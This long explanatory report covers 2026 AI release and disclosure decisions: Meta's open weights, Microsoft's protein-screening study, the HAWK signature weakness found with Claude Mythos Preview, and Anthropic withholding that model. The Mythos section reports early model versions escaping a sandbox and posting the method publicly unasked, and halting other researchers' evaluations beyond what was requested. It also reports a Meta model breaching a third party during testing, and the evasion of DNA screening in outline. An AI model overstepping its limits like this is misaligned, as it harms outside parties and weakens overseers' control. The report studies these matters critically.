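Meta usually tests a model before adding safeguards, which suits open releases. However, each release needs approval from either Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. Wang also promotes the models. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, he called it the company's biggest jump in performance yet, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

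In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker. He said that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could be a stronger check than a committee of employees if the board reviews models before release, but he did not say whether it would. Zuckerberg also chairs the board and controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

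### From closed to open again

Zuckerberg had written on 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was less of a reversal than it sounded, because he had said on a podcast in 2024, according to Fortune, that a significant change in abilities might make openness unsafe. He didn't name a dangerous ability or say which models Meta would withhold.

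Meta's main releases in 2026 followed no simple rule:

| Date in 2026 | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta kept them private |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Meta published them under a permissive licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta had not decided whether to publish them |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Meta published them under its own licence, with some commercial limits |

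ICT Business reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a small model, on the outputs of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 and came out six weeks after the stronger 1.3. Meta was therefore releasing smaller or older models openly while keeping its best one private.

Days before the August releases, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes this as the third such case at an AI company in recent weeks. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, cited these incidents and asked why Meta thought anyone could control a much smarter system. Meta deserves credit for disclosing the breach, but it cannot detect or stop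 the same behaviour in an open model that someone else is running.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has three short paragraphs on safety. Meta said that it gave the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds in its framework. It did not say in the announcement whether the model met them before this training or only afterwards. This matters because users can train the model further, as Meta encourages, and some could remove the safeguards.

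Meta published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Its April framework had called for an updated report when a model moved from closed to open release. By the time outsiders could read the full report, people would already have downloaded the weights, and Meta could not change or recall those copies. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also late, but this was a smaller problem because Google could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

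### Safety reasons and competitive reasons

Meta gave up little by releasing its models openly in 2023 and 2024. It may have sincerely believed in openness, but it also had good business reasons for it. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that it did not want to depend on a rival's technology. He also argued that publishing one model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Llama 2's licence also protected Meta by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission to use the model.

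Meta's reasons for releasing its models openly had changed by April 2026. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta was testing a paid-style developer service for Muse Spark and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Releasing the model's weights for free would have let other companies offer the same model.

Safety is a weaker explanation for keeping the first Muse Spark closed, because Meta published the weights of a more advanced version six months later. If the earlier model had been too dangerous to open, Meta needed to explain why the later one was safe, and extra training that users can undo would not have been enough. Zuckerberg said Meta was returning to open releases because its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was "up and running".

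Competition with China also helps to explain the return. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that Zuckerberg's publicity campaign emphasises competition with Chinese rivals. In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, and that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger their lead. He presents this as a national security matter, but it would also benefit Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's.

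## Telling the right people first: Microsoft's protein study and Anthropic's HAWK finding

A published research finding is as hard to take back as a Meta model that people have already downloaded. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft found that AI could help someone evade the checks companies run before manufacturing DNA. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Both companies used coordinated disclosure, which means telling people who could fix the problem before telling the public. Microsoft took two years to publish its full study and still restricts some of the data. Anthropic published its attack, with working code, less than two months after telling HAWK's designers.

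### The gap in DNA screening

Biologists studying a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, which checks the customer and compares the order with known toxins and viruses. On a Microsoft Research podcast, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience explained that this screening generally relies on similarity to natural sequences. AI tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its predicted shape is much the same, which means the new version might be as harmful as the original.

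Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, raised this possibility while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used freely available software to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening software, which failed to flag them. The designs were only computer predictions, so nobody knows whether the proteins would have been poisonous.

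Horvitz and Wittmann wrote a report and showed it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates the report to 27 October 2023. The Tech (2025) reports that a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and advised against distributing it. Horvitz recalls an official calling it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix.

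The team then had to decide whom else to tell. According to Microsoft's feature *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Shevlane and Dafoe make a broadly similar argument, that people who could easily find a result themselves gain little from hearing it. But someone may have the skill to find a flaw and never think to look for it, so the team still needed to trust the people it told.

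### Repairing the software

Wittmann said all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The fix had only been shown to catch redesigned ricin, so a group of 12 scientists from companies, non-profits and a university extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and focused mainly on those whose predicted shapes suggested they would still work.

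Before the repair, results varied widely between screening programs, and some flagged hardly any of these higher-risk variants. GlobalSpec reports that the programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences afterwards. The remaining 3% matters because an attacker could try more than one design, though they would not know which designs the software missed or whether any of them worked.

Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, about the flaw and how to get the updated software. Some members may have gone without this warning for nine months. But telling them all in 2023 would have meant trusting dozens of competing companies to keep the flaw secret before anyone knew how well the fix worked.

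The repair also helps only if a company screens its orders and installs the new software. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework to steer federal research money towards DNA suppliers that screen, but by October 2025 it was rewriting that framework. Screening will need further updates. Diggans wanted to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it had used were two years old by the time the paper came out. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that worked on the study, expected later tools to design proteins less like natural ones. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it would be a significant challenge in future to predict which newly invented proteins could be dangerous.

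Microsoft's policy lesson from the project is that DNA screening is a critical control point, as it says in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). Wittmann argues that safeguards belong mainly in the wider system, not in the AI models, because the same model can design a medicine or a toxin. There is a good case for this, since a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. This approach also suits Microsoft, which develops protein-design models and would rather governments didn't restrict them.

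### Who reviewed the work at Microsoft

Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. It also has an AI ethics advisory committee, Aether, which Horvitz helped found. Microsoft does not mention either body in its accounts of the protein project. The internal advice it describes came from Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft Security, and his team. Horvitz asked them how companies handle zero days, and the project then set up an emergency response team like those used for serious software flaws.

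Security staff were a sensible choice, because the main problem was how to warn people without helping an attacker. But Horvitz led both the research and its disclosure, and Microsoft does not say that anyone else in the company could have overruled him.

Stronger checks came from outside Microsoft. Most of the study's researchers worked elsewhere, including at companies that make or use screening software, and could have objected to an unsafe plan. The team also consulted government agencies and international biosecurity organisations. These advisers had no veto, but the journal *Science* could refuse the paper. Microsoft could still have posted the work online, though it would have lost a prestigious publication and probably some of its partners.

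By delaying publication, Microsoft also risked another group publishing first, and it paid for an endowment to manage the restricted data permanently. This risk and expense make the project better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, although Microsoft also gained a paper in *Science* and a reputation for handling the problem well.

### Restricted data and replication

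The repair was quick compared with the argument about what to publish, which Wittmann said lasted between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts wanted full openness so that others could check the work and build better defences. Others thought the possible consequences were so bad that the team should never share the details. The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. When it submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out.

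The authors and IBBIS responded with tiered access, which means that the more dangerous the material is, the harder it is to get. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025 with more information than the preprint had contained. IBBIS controls three further sets of material:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged
- the code for producing and testing them

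In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that researchers must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

One objection is that other scientists can't replicate a study without its data. Readers who have only the paper can't confirm the detection rates or check whether the researchers chose unusually easy examples. Scientists made a similar complaint when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code.

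The authors reply that the material is restricted, not secret, and that most researchers with a good reason should be able to get it. Alexanian said they had asked of each item whether publishing it would help an attacker more than the free design tools already did. Rejected applicants get a list of reasons and can challenge them. Publishing more of the data also helped, as Alexanian found that people who had read vaguer papers on AI and biosecurity thought this one much more convincing. *Science* accepted the plan, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

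For a scientist at a recognised institution, this mostly resolves the objection. It works less well for an independent researcher, who must explain the lack of an affiliation, or for a critic whose evidence the non-disclosure terms might cover. The committee could also become slow or overcautious, and applicants would have no other legal source for the data. These are real drawbacks, but smaller than those of withholding the data from everyone.

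The restrictions also fit the danger much better than AlphaFold 3's did, because each item IBBIS controls could save an attacker some work. Their main weakness is that the design tools remain public, so a skilled person could rebuild much of the restricted material. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter) proposes controlling access to some of the tools as well. Until that happens, tiered access mainly keeps the material from people who lack the skill or patience to recreate it.

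### The weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the signature methods now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST invited proposals for replacements. HAWK was one of 40 candidates in the first round and one of the nine remaining candidates that NIST announced on 14 May 2026 in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

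An Anthropic researcher then used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in HAWK. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found and tested an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack exploited a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that earlier attacks had not used.

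The attack made HAWK much weaker than its designers had intended, but it remained hard to break. Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that recovering a secret key from HAWK-512, the smaller of the two main versions, would take 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰, about four trillion times less work. Even so, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need around ten million years.

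Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its finding in June. It also asked academics to check the finding and gave advance copies to unnamed partners in the US government and industry. On 28 July it published a paper and demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list. The code attacks only HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had provided as a challenge, and is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

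Anthropic could safely publish this much because nobody relied on HAWK. No bank had to replace its software, and criminals who downloaded the code would have had nobody to attack. Keeping quiet while HAWK moved closer to becoming a standard would have been more dangerous. NIST had also asked for this kind of work in Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025), which encouraged people to look for attacks on the candidates and errors in their security proofs.

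The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published. They explained that simple remedies, such as doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other methods. Its main attractions had been speed and small keys. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency, but that the underlying mathematics had not failed.

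Ducas also said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human researcher reached similar results later that week. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, describes a weaker attack that another researcher had developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. Anthropic therefore could not have kept the weakness secret for long.

The disclosure did Anthropic little harm and brought it useful publicity. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, and the result supported its claim that the model was unusually capable. The disclosure was no less responsible for that, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened its own business.

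### How this differs from ordinary software flaws

With an ordinary software flaw, such as the ChatGPT leak that DeepMind's researchers reported, the finder usually warns the maker privately and sets a date for publication. Microsoft and Anthropic had to adapt this practice:

| | Ordinary software flaw | DNA screening | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The program's maker | Makers of screening software and DNA companies | The designers, or NIST by rejecting the scheme |
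| Private warning before publication | Often 90 days | About 14 months from discovery to the preprint | Four to eight weeks |
| What the finders published | Usually full details once a fix exists | The main results, with restricted access to some data and code | The full attack and demonstration code |
| Who remained exposed | People who had not installed the fix | Anyone at risk from sequences the software missed or companies that did not screen | Nobody, as HAWK had no users |

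A fixed deadline stops a software maker from putting off a repair indefinitely. Microsoft describes no such deadline, and its partners did not seem to need one, since they repaired the first problem within weeks. But without a deadline, the public has to rely on whoever found the problem to decide when it is safe to disclose it. Wittmann and Alexanian hoped that other teams could use their example to publish faster.

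The details of a software flaw also become less dangerous as people update their programs, but a harmful protein design could remain dangerous for as long as even one supplier fails to recognise it, so Microsoft and IBBIS planned for permanent restrictions. Anthropic had no comparable reason to restrict the HAWK attack, because HAWK's designers could remove the danger by withdrawing the scheme.

### Why a finding is easier to check than a model

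The HAWK result is especially easy to verify. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. They don't need to have access to Mythos Preview or trust Anthropic. Qtonic Quantum reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement. HAWK's designers, who had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake, withdrew their scheme.

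Some findings are harder to check. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the encryption method that protects much of the internet, at the same time. The attack would still take far too much computing to run. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, and Green warns that even a computer-checked proof can be misleading if the theorem is badly stated.

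The protein study falls between these two results. DNA companies could run the designs through their own screening software and see what it missed, and approved researchers can now repeat the test. The test doesn't show whether the proteins would be harmful. But the vulnerability in the software is real either way, because the software is supposed to flag suspicious orders before anyone knows whether the proteins are harmful.

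When a lab says that a whole model is too dangerous to release, it makes a much broader claim than when it reports a specific finding, because it is predicting what thousands of people might do with the model and how well its safeguards would stop them. Outsiders can't test that prediction properly without access to the model, and the model's abilities may change with better prompts or further training. There may be no result, like a recovered key, that would settle the argument. With a specific finding, there are also usually particular people who can act on it, such as HAWK's designers, and they can say when the lab told them and whether the warning was useful.

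This applies only to findings that a lab discloses. Anthropic says it has begun to examine other cryptographic schemes, and that researchers, governments and industry still need to work out what to do if an AI finds a serious flaw in one that people already use. A lab whose AI found such a flaw might have good reason to stay silent for months, and outsiders would have nothing to check until it disclosed the finding.

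## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK, and said it would not release it publicly. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. No major developer had called a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

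Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class with added safeguards. Some critics concluded that the original warning had been a stunt, while others thought Anthropic had lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone.

### The 24-hour internal review

Anthropic had to decide whether its own staff could use the model before deciding whether the public could. Its 245-page *System Card* (2026) describes both decisions.

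Early in training, the model looked so capable that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own systems. Previously, staff could use a new model as soon as it had done well enough in tests during training. This time, for 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of tools where it could act by itself, such as the programming assistant Claude Code. A team of security specialists and safety researchers ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real requests from staff, checked whether the model was hiding its abilities and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals. Research leaders reviewed its recommendation, and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February.

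The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, the model had instructions to break out of a sandbox, a computer with very limited internet access, and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations too.

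Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear during long tasks, which the tests imitated poorly, and the short deadline had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The review could have stopped internal use, so it had more power than an advisory committee. But a day was too short, and the people who made the final decision worked for the company that wanted to use the model.

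### The cybersecurity findings

Anthropic decided against a public release mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. Mythos Preview could find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and write exploits to take advantage of them.

One test used flaws that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

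The system card also reports that, in tests by an outside group, the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox.

Anthropic reasoned that if everyone had the model, its skill at fixing software would be just as useful for attacking software. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that a head start helps defenders more in software security than it would against voice fraud.

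### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners for the limited release, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, along with $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

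Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for signs of misuse but did not block risky requests, because defenders often need to write an exploit to show that a flaw matters. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners, as Google's Fairwind Program did later in the year.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to an update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The makers of Firefox fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as they had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and gave more detailed figures for these:

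| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed, out of those 530 | 75 |

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found these results suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

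Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since the project was only about six weeks old and the usual 90 days for coordinated disclosure had not passed. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. But Schneier's point about trust still holds for those 90 days, because outsiders could not check most of the findings that justified withholding the model.

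The low number of fixes also shows that a head start has limits. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, so a two-month delay would leave many unfixed. Anthropic could, however, say who was using the delay and for what, which OpenAI could not do during the first months of GPT-2's release.

### A decision the policy did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. Under that policy, which deals with catastrophes, the company concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. Yet Scientific American reported that Anthropic had warned on its website that the fallout from such hacking abilities "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security.

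Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did not cover hacking, so it did not require the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Its four thresholds are help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit serious sabotage, and AI that greatly speeds up research. The previous version mentioned cyberattacks, but only as an ability that Anthropic was still assessing, so it probably would not have required the decision either.

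Google DeepMind and Meta did have thresholds for cyberattacks. Based only on the three companies' policies, a reader would have expected Anthropic to be the least likely to withhold a model because of hacking. A lab's framework is therefore a poor guide to how the lab will respond to a danger it omits.

Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its policy required, but a voluntary restriction comes with no published conditions for ending it. If the policy had included a threshold for hacking, outsiders could have asked in June whether Anthropic had met the conditions for release. Instead, Anthropic could release a similar model whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

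The part of the policy that did apply was also disputed. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company published this discussion later than required. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it matters whether giving only some people access to a model counts as deployment.

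### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the first version, published in 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

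Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

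Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also become more interested in competing over AI than in regulating it. Some of the security that the most capable models might need was more than any single company could provide.

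In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals against which it would grade itself. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. METR has since reviewed part of one report anyway.

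Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. For instance, if it clearly leads its competitors and is about to build a model above a certain level of capability, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below that level, though it was less confident than for any earlier model.

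The change drew heavy criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself and had always paid too little attention to the harm current AI does.

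The most balanced assessment is Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had still allowed people to believe that the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves a promise in place but wouldn't follow it.

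That is a fair defence of replacing a promise that Anthropic no longer meant to keep. But the old promise was also useful because breaking it publicly would have embarrassed the company. As Williams and Freund note, calling a risk unacceptable in a report while justifying a release would not cause the same reaction as a pause.

Version 3 also removed a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this threshold out with confidence. Two weeks later, on the day the new policy took effect, it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. The timing may be a coincidence, and Anthropic did publish a separate assessment of the model's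 alignment risks. But the company no longer had to decide whether its strongest model had crossed the threshold.

On 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Glasswing then showed that one company's restraint can be useful even if competitors continue, because the partners could fix software before similar models became common. The argument against acting alone is stronger for dangers that nobody can fix in a few months.

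### Evidence that the danger was real

The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, of industrial systems, in three of ten.

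The simulated networks had no security staff to stop the attack, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He still told Scientific American that the model was "a big deal", though unlikely to end the world. Many real organisations are also poorly defended, so the result still justifies some caution.

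Critics also questioned the evidence about real software. At the time of the announcement, Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there) and no comparison with existing automated tools. In newspaper remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another commentator, Ajder, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

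Khlaaf was right about the initial announcement. A tool that reports thousands of flaws is not much use if most of them aren't real. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, from Tom's Hardware, pointed out that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. The figures from May partly answer the objection. Of the 1,752 flaws that people checked, 9.4% were false positives, but over a third were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. The false-positive rate could also be higher among the unchecked flaws if the reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

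Results also varied between projects. The security company VulnCheck describes a set of five findings that contained one confirmed vulnerability, three false positives and a bug that did not affect security. The May figures still did not show how many of the flaws an older tool would have caught.

Some critics accepted that the model was good but denied that it was a large advance. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, wrote in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that early tests suggested the model was a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made a similar argument in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He added that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation". That qualification matters because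 it is much easier to spot a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code than to find it in a whole program.

A modest rise in a benchmark score can also come with a large practical change. On CyberGym the model improved by 16 percentage points, but in the Firefox test it went from almost never producing a working exploit to doing so routinely. The institute's later results also suggest unusually fast progress. In February 2026 it had estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.5's result also means Anthropic's lead was short.

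### A shortage of computing power

*Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI gave investors a different explanation, that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve such a large model. As a rival, OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Compute Needs Delay Release, 'Spud' Likely First* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, offers a little support for the idea. It describes a leaked note in which Anthropic wrote that the model had to become "much more efficient" before a general release.

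A large model is expensive to run, and chips serving customers cannot be used for anything else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* treats this as the main problem facing the biggest technology companies. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment, the company was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own programming and data generation, so a public release would have competed with that work for chips.

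But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why Anthropic would confine partners to cybersecurity or give away up to $100 million worth of use. A company that only needed to save computing power could have raised the price or limited how much each customer used. The shortage may well have made Anthropic more willing to wait, but the company has not published enough about its computing capacity for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

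### The charge of publicity-seeking

Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and former White House adviser, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". Many of his colleagues thought the model was more or less what they had expected. He also noted that security companies have an incentive to emphasise the worst case.

Marcus went further after the June release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compared it to GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of following the same routine of "scare, hype, release". Anthropic's founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all been at OpenAI in 2019, when it released GPT-2. Marcus also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the Mythos announcement.

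OpenAI, with GPT-2, and Anthropic, with Mythos Preview, both described a model as dangerous, got a great deal of attention and released something similar within months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* gives the best argument for distinguishing the two cases, which is that OpenAI was being cautious about a danger it could not specify, whereas Anthropic feared that anyone with a credit card could obtain attacks on most of the world's software. The evidence also differs. OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found almost none, while software makers confirmed and fixed flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

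A public release would have given users structured access to the model, not its weights as with GPT-2, so Anthropic could have cut off users who misbehaved. This weakens Anthropic's case for withholding the model, though an attacker might need only one session to find a valuable flaw and could use it long after losing access.

The model's danger best explains why Anthropic restricted it to defenders. A desire for attention probably influenced how Anthropic presented the decision, since it could have let the UK institute publish its results first and recruited partners more quietly. Anthropic gave up roughly two months of general sales, a larger sacrifice than the one made with GPT-2 by OpenAI, which had no products at the time. But Anthropic gained publicity and closer ties with many of the largest technology companies, so the decision is only moderate evidence of good faith.

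### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer restrictions. If someone asks Fable 5 about a high-risk subject in biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The user sees a message about the switch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

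Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Penn said Anthropic had tested the safeguards internally and with outside attackers, and had initially made them "deliberately more conservative" than necessary.

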